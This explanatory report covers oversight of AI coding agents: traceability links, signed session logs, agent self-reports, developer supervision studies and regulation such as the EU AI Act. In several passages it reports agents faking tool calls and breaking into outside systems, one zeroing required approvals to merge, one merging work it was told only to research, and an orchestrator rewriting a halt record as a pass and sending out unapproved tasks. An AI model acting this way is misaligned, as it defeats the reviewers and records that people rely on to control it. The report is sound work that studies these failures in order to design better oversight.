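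The links also rely on the agent's cooperation. If the agent edits a file without recording it, the check flags the file afterwards but can't prevent the edit. A false link is harder to catch, because Madatha's software doesn't judge whether the code is correct. Suppose the approved specification does require a readable archive copy of every deleted record. An agent could link that criterion to a test that only counts archived records, and the trace would look complete.

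A trace can also be complete and accurate but lead back to the wrong requirement. If the approved specification for the cleanup job contains only the time limit, the trace has one criterion, one file and one passing test. The hash confirms that nobody has changed the specification since its approval, even though the job destroys records every night.

Links are more useful if they also run from existing code back to the requirement it was written to meet. Somebody asked for the archive copy years ago. If a record linked that request to the copying step, deleting the step would leave the old requirement with no code to meet it, and a program could report this without any information about the new request.

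*TraceDev* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps links of this kind in a graph that connects requirements, design diagrams and code. In the paper's motivating example, which resembles the archive, a use case for a tourism system required that the agency be logged in. Another tool generated code that followed the main steps but silently left out that condition. TraceDev's five cooperating agents successfully implemented 54% of the tourism system's requirements, more than twice the rate of either comparison system. They failed on the other 46%, so linking a requirement to code doesn't ensure that the code is right.

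In *RepoTrace*, Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) create the links before the agent edits anything. They first studied 2,656 trajectories in which agents extended the same software over many rounds, with a new requirement each time. In failed rounds after the first, 55% of the edits to source files were in files that a human solution didn't change. Some of those edits may have been legitimate, since a problem can have more than one solution, but others clearly weren't. For example, one agent unnecessarily rewrote a shared file and lost an existing validation command.

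RepoTrace maps how the project's files depend on one another and asks a language model which of them the new requirement concerns. It then adds a message to the request that names the likely targets and the earlier features that the change might affect. The table gives the share of rounds in which every test passed, including tests from earlier rounds:

| Model and harness | Without RepoTrace (%) | With RepoTrace (%) |
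|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Terminus-2 | 14.1 | 36.4 |
| GLM-5.2, Terminus-2 | 16.2 | 36.2 |
| MiniMax-M3, Terminus-2 | 23.4 | 28.3 |
| Qwen3.7-Max, Terminus-2 | 11.9 | 11.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Claude Code | 44.7 | 54.9 |

The gains vary a lot, and Qwen3.7-Max didn't benefit. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro on Terminus-2, the clearest effect was on older features. Averaged over later rounds, the pass rate on tests from previous rounds rose from 57% to 89%. In the cleanup job, a message that listed archiving among the affected features might have changed the plan.

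RepoTrace, however, saves its records before the agent starts editing. They contain a prediction of what a requirement would affect, not proof that it was met, so a reviewer still needs to check the finished change.

### What a later reviewer needs on record

Imagine that an auditor finds a gap in the archive four months after the merge. The commit identifies the deleted lines and whoever committed them. To find out what went wrong, the auditor also needs:

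- the original request, to see whether it mentioned the archive
- every version of the plan, since the agent may have dropped the copying before or after the developer approved it
- the approvals, with the name of each person and the exact version they approved
- the tool calls and their results, including the failed timing test that may have prompted the change
- the identity of the final commit, which ties all of this to the code now in use

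Companies often have several of these items in different places, with nothing to connect them. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) proposes a format that links an agent's sessions to the commit they produced. Both authors work at JFrog, which sells a registry for storing software components, and their design needs a registry to hold the logs. The paper describes the design but doesn't report any use of it, so its benefits are untested.

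For each session, a collector records the prompts, the agent's reasoning and replies, and every tool call with its input and result. When the work is committed, the software creates a signed statement that lists the commit, the person accountable for it, the harness, and the hash of every session log. Before a merge or a release, a program called a gate checks the signature, confirms that the statement refers to the right commit, and recomputes the hashes. If the statement is missing or a log doesn't match, the gate blocks the change.

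The collector and the signing key have to be out of the agent's reach, because an agent that can edit its own log can remove the evidence. Kainan and Hershman cite the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents left their assigned tasks during internal tests and broke into another company's systems. Independent investigators found faked tool calls in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated.

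A valid signature shows only that an authorised signer produced the statement and that nobody has altered it since. The statement may still be untrue or incomplete. For example, if a session never passed through the collector, its log will be missing. The format also does not guarantee answers to all of the auditor's questions. The company can leave out the fields for human reviewers and for the tasks behind a change, and there is no dedicated field for successive versions of a plan, although the session logs may contain them.

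A gate can easily check whether the statement names a reviewer, but it is harder to decide whether the code meets a written requirement. Kainan and Hershman suggest having a language model or similar program read the logs and sign a separate verdict, though the verdict would be only as accurate as the model.

They also mention Agent Trace as a possible addition. This draft format from January 2026 records who or what wrote each line of code, so a reviewer could trace a suspicious line to its author. It may help less with the cleanup job, where the harm came from removing lines, because those lines are no longer there to have a record attached.

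### Making the agent report its own decisions

Few reviewers will read a log of several hundred steps, so the agent could also report the decisions that a person ought to check. Sun and colleagues added such reports to Codex. Their software divides the record of a run into separate activities, each linked to the messages, commands and results that belong to it. At certain points it makes the agent review that evidence:

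- An **ambiguity review** asks whether the request or plan leaves open a choice that could substantially affect the work.
- An **adjustment review** looks at changes to the planned approach and asks whether they need further checks, disclosure or the user's approval.
- A **result review** asks whether the evidence supports what the agent is about to conclude.

The researchers tested the reviews on five research tasks based on documented problems. In one, the agent's checks of a connection to an outside service all passed, but the records contained only an earlier saved response, so nobody knew whether the live connection worked. In another, the agent switched to a backup method after a failure, which changed how the experiment generated its random numbers. Codex disclosed the problem in all five tasks with the reviews and in none without them. The researchers chose the cases to illustrate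 the method, so this success rate probably won't hold elsewhere.

The results were less encouraging in their larger test, which used 100 real programming sessions in which a user had objected to something the agent did. Eight models received the record of each session up to the objection and had to identify the decision that needed checking. When the evidence was already organised for them, the best models cited at least one key piece of evidence in 61% of sessions, compared with 55% for the best model reading the plain record. A report of this kind will therefore miss many decisions that users care about.

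For the cleanup job, a useful report might read: "The timing test failed because the archive accepts only four connections. I then removed the copying step, which the approved plan required." Each sentence should point to the test result or the edit behind it, so the reviewer can check it in a minute.

Without such references, an agent's account of its work is much weaker evidence than a log. A harness logs each event as it happens, while the agent writes its explanation afterwards from whatever is in its context. The context includes the earlier messages but not the calculations that led to a particular command, so the explanation is a plausible reconstruction. The Replit agent's claim that it panicked was one such reconstruction.

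Reasoning that the model wrote before it acted is somewhat better evidence than an explanation written afterward, because the model didn't yet know how things would turn out. It may still omit the factor that decided the action. Logs can also miss things, as when Claude Code's shell tool altered commands between the agent and the machine. A company can catch such changes by also logging commands where they run. The agent's explanation is still useful because it can help a reviewer find the right part of a long log.

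### What can be undone

If a reviewer rejects the cleanup change before the merge, the developer discards a few edits. In Madatha's software, rejected work goes back to the start of the phase under review, and the log records the rejection. But if the agent has already altered a database or contacted an outside service, somebody has to reverse those actions separately, using the log of tool calls.

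| What changed | Remedy | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Revert the commit | Later work that depends on the change |
| Data that exists in a backup | Restore the missing records | Time without the data, and possible conflicts with newer entries |
| Data with no other copy | None | Permanent loss |
| An exposed password or key | Replace it | Whatever somebody did with it in the meantime |
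| Emails, payments or orders sent to others | Correct, refund or cancel, if the other party agrees | Decisions that people have already made because of them |

Even the revert in the first row gets harder with time. After four months, another team may have scheduled its own job in the two hours the faster cleanup freed. Reverting the commit would make the cleanup take three hours again and collide with that job.

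Delay does the most harm when data is being lost. Suppose 2,000 records expire each night, and the company backs up the main database every day before the cleanup runs and keeps each backup for 30 days. If somebody notices the missing archive copies within the first 30 days, the backups still contain every deleted record, so the company can copy them into the archive. If nobody notices for 90 days, the job has deleted 180,000 records. The oldest remaining backup contains only the 60,000 deleted in the last 30 nights, and the other 120,000 are gone. Backups can also disappear before the 30 days are up, as they did at PocketOS.

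The company therefore has to keep deleted data for longer than it takes to discover a mistake. If it audits the archive every three months, a 30-day backup isn't enough. It could move expired records to a holding area for four months before deleting them for good, or find mistakes sooner. A nightly check that every record removed from the database has a readable copy in the archive would have revealed the mistake after the first run, when the company could have restored the 2,000 affected records from that day's backup.

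## Human supervision in practice and what rules ask of it

Nearly every control on a coding agent needs a person at some point to answer a question, approve a plan or respond to an alert. A developer who spent five uninterrupted minutes on the cleanup plan would probably notice that it deletes the archive copies. But the same developer may face dozens of plans, prompts and diffs in a day, most of which contain nothing wrong.

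### What developers do before, during and after a run

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 and found four forms of oversight:

- **Control in advance** covers settings and standing instructions, such as a list of things the agent may never delete. Some developers spent a lot of time on these, while others kept the defaults.
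- **Joint planning** means drafting and revising a plan with the agent. Developers also split large tasks into pieces they could test separately, and sometimes wrote the crucial lines of code themselves to show the agent what they wanted.
- **Live monitoring** means following the agent's actions or reasoning while it works, and stepping in when it goes wrong.
- **Later review** means checking the result by reading the diff, running tests or asking another model.

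The developers talked most about reviewing an agent's work afterward and rarely monitored it live. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that small tasks finish too quickly to be worth watching. Correcting an agent midway also tended to work badly. One developer found that the agent didn't get back on track, so he or she had to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

*The Work Behind Delegation* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026) treats waiting as a separate stage of supervision. The researchers watched 19 developers use agents on their own projects for about 40 minutes each, then asked them to draw how they supervise. Several developers distinguished monitoring from waiting, when they handed over a plan and turned to a second agent, other work or YouTube. The researchers also analysed Reddit discussions, in which developers said that a good plan let them stop watching, in some cases for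 days.

Putting the effort into the plan makes sense if the agent then follows it. Several developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed assumed that it does, and treated the plan as an accurate account of the work when they reviewed the result. That assumption is dangerous for the cleanup job. If the agent drops the copying after a failed timing test, a developer who reviews the work by rereading the approved plan will wrongly conclude that every record was archived.

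Some developers also took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or skimmed the agent's summary for anything odd. One shipped a feature in a programming language they had learned within the past month because the lines "looked legit". Another gave two agents the same prompt and felt safer when they agreed. But developers didn't use these shortcuts everywhere. One read and approved every line that went into a larger system, while another let the agent act freely on throwaway prototypes, which seems a reasonable way to ration effort.

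Both studies are small. Twelve of the 17 interviewees worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and most delegated small tasks. The researchers asked what developers did before, during and after a run, so the sequence of four forms partly reflects their questions. Park and colleagues showed participants an older theory of supervision, developed for autopilots and industrial robots, before asking for the drawings. Their short sessions also couldn't show what happens when an agent works unwatched for days.

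### Careful with code, less careful with actions

Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. They recruited first through social media posts and referrals, mainly on LinkedIn, and then through Prolific, a platform that pays people to answer surveys. They received 583 submissions and rejected nearly two-thirds, including 251 completed suspiciously fast.

Of the developers kept in the sample, 57% said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when necessary. The most common reasons for stepping in were that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or had changed more than the developer asked for (51%). Fewer intervened because the agent was about to touch a forbidden file (35%) or run a risky command (34%). An action check can handle the last two problems, but the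 first three require someone who knows the purpose of the work.

In the survey, 64 of the 105 developers (61%) who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote also said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The share among the other developers was 67%, a difference that could easily be chance. Developers who review code carefully apparently aren't much more careful than others with the permission prompts that appear while the agent is writing it.

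The figure is less alarming than it may sound, because it includes anyone who answered "often" for at least one of the seven types of action in the survey. The share who often approved a particular type with little or no review ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services. Some of those approvals were probably sensible, since a familiar, harmless command doesn't need close review every time.

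Knowing about the dangers didn't make developers more careful. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues accounted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more requests. Warning developers about incidents is therefore unlikely to be enough. Developers who inspected diffs approved four types of action more carefully, including destructive commands. Diffs may give them something concrete to judge, or cautious developers may be more likely both to inspect diffs and to approve actions carefully.

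Only 20% of the developers logged or audited what their agents did. Among the rest, a hasty approval may leave no record that anyone will review.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026), which Wu and colleagues cite, uses records of what people did in Claude Code instead of what they remember doing. It reports that experienced users let the agent proceed automatically more often, but also interrupt it more often. They may have switched from judging each step to watching the whole run, which would be sensible if they really are watching. But usage logs can't show whether someone was paying attention between interruptions, or whether an interruption prevented a mistake. People who found agents frustrating may also have quit before they became experienced users.

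Approval fatigue is a plausible reason for careless approvals. If a developer runs five agents and each asks for permission 12 times an hour, a request arrives every minute on average. Wu and colleagues cite research in which people paid less attention to warnings as they saw more of them. It is not yet known whether developers also read requests less closely as a session goes on. Fatigue from supervision in general is better documented. In the survey, 83% said that agents had reduced their workload, yet 63% found at least five of ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding. Half sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

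These survey figures are self-reported, and people misremember and rarely like to describe themselves as careless, so the true share of hasty approvals could be higher. The survey also can't show how many of those approvals were mistakes. It used a convenience sample of 105 current agent users, most of them in the United States, so the 61% can't be generalized to the profession. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way.

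### When the record doesn't show who decided

*Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) shows how little a company's approval records can reveal. Manji leads engineering at Bashi AI, a London start-up with three engineers that was preparing for a security audit. Under the company's rule, a change could enter the main version only after someone other than its author had approved it and the required test had passed.

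Between 3 and 16 October 2026, all 263 merges into the main version, excluding automatic updates of outside components, met both conditions. But for 71 of them (27%), the only approval was one that a coding agent had submitted through Manji's GitHub account. In 57 of those 71, the change itself also showed signs of an agent's work. GitHub recorded all 71 approvals as ordinary approvals by the technical lead, so two people appeared to have been involved in each merge.

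This doesn't prove that nobody looked at the 71 changes. Manji personally made some of the decisions and had an agent submit them, but left others to the agent and kept no record of which were which. The other 192 merges rested on the two engineers' accounts, but those reviews weren't purely human either. One engineer had agents read the diff, run the tests and draft the review, then checked the agents' findings and decided.

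The record also loses conditions that people attach to an approval. One engineer approved two changes on the condition that somebody fix a misleading figure. The platform stored these as ordinary approvals, and both changes were merged without the fix. A comment on the cleanup job such as "fine, as long as the archive copies stay" would not have been binding either. Manji recommends putting conditions in a request for changes, which blocks the merge.

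An agent can also execute something other than what a person approved. Manji's company told one agent only to research a question and report back, but it merged two pull requests. Agents also had access to the settings that enforced the review rule. On 29 September, before the company began enforcing the rule continuously, a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged a change and restored the setting ten seconds later.

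Manji proposes giving agents their own accounts, counting only approvals from people, and letting only people change the protection settings. The company had not yet tried this. One tiny start-up can't show how common the problem is elsewhere, and Manji was the researcher, the manager and the person whose approvals were in question. But any company whose agents work through employees' accounts could have the same gap, and might not find it in time. Claude Code deletes its session transcripts after about 30 days, so an auditor who arrived four months after the cleanup job's merge might find an approval but no transcript to explain it.

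The two engineers both said their reviews were useful when they tested a change against something outside the diff, such as real data or extreme values, and added little when they only read the diff. For the cleanup job, that would mean running it on test records and then opening the archive to check whether the copies are there.

### Where control sits when nobody reads every line

Reading everything that agents produce soon becomes impractical. In the 12-week project that Davis and colleagues describe, one engineer directed agents that produced about 420,000 lines of production code. The repository holds 18,662 commits, or roughly 220 per day. Reading them at one minute each would take almost four hours a day. The engineer instead focused on recurring failures and turned them into lasting controls, such as automatic checks on later code.

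*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes a more extreme case, in which a woman with no formal training in software engineering used coding agents to build and run a platform for a healthcare practice. She couldn't realistically control the agents by reading their code. Instead, she approved the approach before an agent started building and tried the result in a private test version. She also decided what went live and which lessons the agents could save for later sessions, so she controlled when their work began to affect the practice or became permanent. The agents had no access to live data.

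This worked well for things she could see, such as whether a page behaved properly, but less well for hidden problems. Several monitors checked that steps in the backup process had happened, but not that a usable backup existed. An audit stopped running without reporting a failure. Another report calculated its pass rate only from checks that had returned a result, so the total excluded missing checks. In the most serious incident, a monitor wrongly flagged legitimate long-running work as a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the practice's operations.

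The archive in the cleanup job is a hidden outcome of this kind. A developer can see at once that the job finishes in 40 minutes, but has to check the archive to find out whether records are missing. Ferris and Bonilla's operator learned not to trust a test just because it passed. She recreated the failure it was meant to catch and checked that the test failed. A developer could do the same by running the cleanup job with copying switched off and checking that the archive test fails.

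In a second case, people approved every stage. In *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, Abdo and Brom (2026) analysed nine of their own projects and features, which included software, books and papers. They approved the specification, the plan and the task list, each before the next stage began. One agent carried out the tasks, and each task listed the files the agent could change. A second agent, the orchestrator, assigned the tasks and compared the files before and after each block of work. It was supposed to stop if it found a change to a file that no task had listed.

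The orchestrator recorded undeclared changes in 11 of 247 checks. Most were harmless, and six came from a cloud file-syncing program. The orchestrator halted the work because of the check in only four cases. In another, it recorded that the work had to stop, then almost at once tried to change the entry to a pass. Its script altered the wrong line, so the original entry survived, but the work continued. The 11 cases are an undercount, because Abdo and Brom found other undeclared changes that the orchestrator had recorded as clean.

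In one case, the orchestrator asked whether to keep a chapter's figures or replace them, and took an ambiguous reply as permission to replace them. It added four tasks to a list that the two men had already approved. A third agent reviewed the new tasks and objected that nobody had approved them, but the orchestrator sent them out within two minutes. The original figures later had to be restored.

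The comparison is useful even though neither study had a control group, and Abdo and Brom were designers, users and subjects at the same time. In the healthcare case, the agents couldn't reach live data whatever they decided. In the gated workflow, almost every control was a written instruction to the same model it was supposed to restrain, and when the orchestrator had to choose whether to continue, it usually did. Bashi AI had the same weakness. Software fully enforced only three of 45 corrections that Manji's company gave its agents as standing rules.

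### Which decisions deserve attention

If people can't examine everything, they have to choose. A simple calculation helps to show what the choice depends on. Let *p* be the chance that a decision is wrong, *L* the loss if it goes through, *d* the chance that this particular reviewer would notice the mistake, and *c* the cost of the review. Reviewing the decision is worthwhile if

p × d × L > c

Suppose a review takes ten minutes. A variable name might have a 5% chance of being wrong, and a reviewer might have an 80% chance of catching the error. If changing the name later would take five minutes, the review would save an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × 5 = 0.2 minutes. Removing the archive copies might have a 20% chance of being wrong, with a 50% chance that a reviewer would catch the mistake. If reconstructing the lost records could take 200 hours, the review would save an average of 0.2 × 0.5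 × 12,000 = 1,200 minutes. These numbers are invented, but even if both savings were off by a factor of ten, only the second review would save more time than it takes.

*L* is large when a decision is hard to reverse or reaches many people and systems. *p* is large when there is doubt about the purpose. Here are some decisions from the cleanup job:

| Decision | Can people undo it? | Reach | Doubt about purpose | Who should decide |
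|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name of a variable | Yes | One file | None | The agent |
| Number of connections to the archive | Yes | Everyone who uses the archive | Little | The agent, after a timed trial |
| Finishing in 75 minutes instead of under an hour | Yes | People who need the database in the morning | Some | The developer |
| Deleting records when the archive is down | No | Every record that expires that night | Great, since nobody has decided | The records manager |
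| Ending the archive copies | No | Every expired record | Great | The person responsible for record retention |

Doubt is the hardest of the three to judge. The agent that dropped the copying did not treat the decision as doubtful, because nothing in the request indicated that the archive mattered. A rule that sends decisions to a person only when the agent is unsure would miss this one. A safer rule also covers changes that software can detect, such as those that delete data, stop something the program used to do or affect another team's system. A team can then check a random sample of the decisions classed as routine to see whether the sorting works.

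The value of a review depends on *d*, the chance that the reviewer notices a mistake. A developer who has never heard of the retention duty might have only a 5% chance of catching the missing archive, which would cut the value of the review from 1,200 minutes to 120. This is another reason to send the question to the records manager. Unnecessary prompts may also tire reviewers and lower *d* for every decision, including the important ones.

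Developers seem to want something similar. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% wanted the agent to check in before changing critical, live or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to check in when instructions were ambiguous. The researchers also asked what would make developers give agents more freedom, and 59% of the 175 usable answers mentioned limits on what the agent can do, a clearer view of what it is doing, or a way to undo its actions.

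Developers' habits are less consistent than their wishes. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in how much autonomy they gave agents, while differences between activities, such as testing and security work, explained 2.1%. One developer might carefully review a risky change that a colleague would not review at all. Supervision would depend less on who is working that day if the team agreed on common rules and had software enforce them.

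### What the rules require

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for malfunctions, avoid over-relying on its output, override that output and stop the system. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign this work to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

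An ordinary coding agent isn't a high-risk system under the Act. That category covers AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, and AI intended for listed sensitive uses, including hiring, credit scoring and safety functions in critical infrastructure. Writing software isn't on the list. An agent could become high-risk through its use, for instance if a company deployed it to evaluate employees' performance. If an ordinary agent writes the code for a hiring system, the oversight duties apply to the finished hiring system, not to the agent. The claim by Dhanorkar and colleagues that oversight is becoming a strict legal mandate for engineering organisations is therefore true only of those organisations' high-risk work.

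The high-risk duties don't apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

Even where Article 14 applies, it concerns the running system and its output, and doesn't require an agent to write a plan or a person to approve one. A company could choose to treat a plan as output that people may reject. The article also emphasizes watching the system in operation, but the developers in the interview study seldom did so.

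The voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published in January 2026, comes closer to covering an agent's plan. It says organisations should restrict an agent's tools and access in advance and define checkpoints where a person has to approve, particularly before high-stakes or irreversible actions. It also suggests recording the agent's plan so that a user can check it.

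A checkpoint for irreversible actions might not stop the change to the cleanup job, because the agent only edits a file. A company following the framework would need to apply the checkpoint to what the code will do as well as to what the agent does.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the Secure Software Development Framework, a set of practices for any organisation that makes software. They include defining security requirements, assigning responsibilities, reviewing the design, and reviewing and testing the code. The design review is the nearest equivalent to plan review, but it checks whether the design meets security requirements, so it would catch the missing archive only if the company had recorded archiving as one of them. A 2024 supplement covers the development of AI models and systems, not delegating ordinary programming to an agent.

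NIST began separate work on agents in early 2026. One of its first papers covers how to identify agents, how a person can delegate authority to them, and how to record what they do. These questions bear directly on the problem at Bashi AI, where nobody could tell a person's approval from an agent's. The paper does not cover whether a plan serves its purpose. NIST's guidance is voluntary unless a contract or a government body requires it.

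**SOC 2.** Many software companies feel more pressure from their customers' auditors than from any of these texts. SOC 2 is a set of audit criteria for companies that handle other people's data. Manji explains that, under its change management criterion, a company should authorise, test, approve and implement changes in a controlled way. The criterion doesn't prescribe review by a second person, which Bashi AI chose to offer as evidence. Manji expects an auditor to read the 71 agent-submitted approvals as the technical lead's own unless the company discloses that an agent submitted them, though no auditor has yet examined the case.

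| Rule | Does it reach the plan? | Does it bind? | Where responsibility falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | No, only the running system and its output | Yes, for high-risk systems, from December 2027 at the earliest | Provider for the design, deployer for assigning capable people |
| Singapore's framework | Partly, through checkpoints and recorded plans | No | The organisation and the people to whom it gives each role |
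| NIST's secure development framework | Partly, through review of the design for security | Only if a contract or public body requires it | Whoever the organisation names |
| NIST's early work on agent identity | No, only access, actions and records | No | Aims to link an agent's actions to a person |
| SOC 2, change management | No, only the control of changes | Only for companies that undergo the audit | The audited company |

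### Who answers for an approved plan that proves wrong

None of these rules settles who is at fault inside a company when someone approves a plan in good faith and the plan turns out to be wrong. Only people and organisations, not agents, can bear legal responsibility. If the law obliges the company to keep the expired records, the company is responsible for losing them, whether a person or an agent wrote the code. It may try to recover some of the cost from the agent's vendor, but that would depend on their contract and on whether the product was defective. A defect would be hard to argue if the agent followed the request.

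Within the company, the developer who clicked the approval button is the obvious person to blame. In the survey, 46% of developers worried about being held responsible for code that they didn't fully understand or that no longer felt like their own. Blaming the developer is fair if the plan clearly showed that the copies would stop and the developer knew why they mattered. It is much less fair if the plan mentioned only "redundant disk operations" or if nobody had told the developer about the retention duty. The fault then lies more with whoever arranged for a developer alone to approve a decision about company records.

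Manji suggests that a team should define what an approval means. At Bashi AI, one engineer's approval meant that a person had checked the agents' findings and accepted the change, not that anyone had read every line. A company could apply the same idea to plans. The developer would approve the method for the cleanup job, and the records manager would approve what happens to the records. Each approval would name the exact version of the plan and come from an account that no agent can use. If records still went missing, the company could see whether someone had approved a bad plan or the agent had departed from the approved plan.
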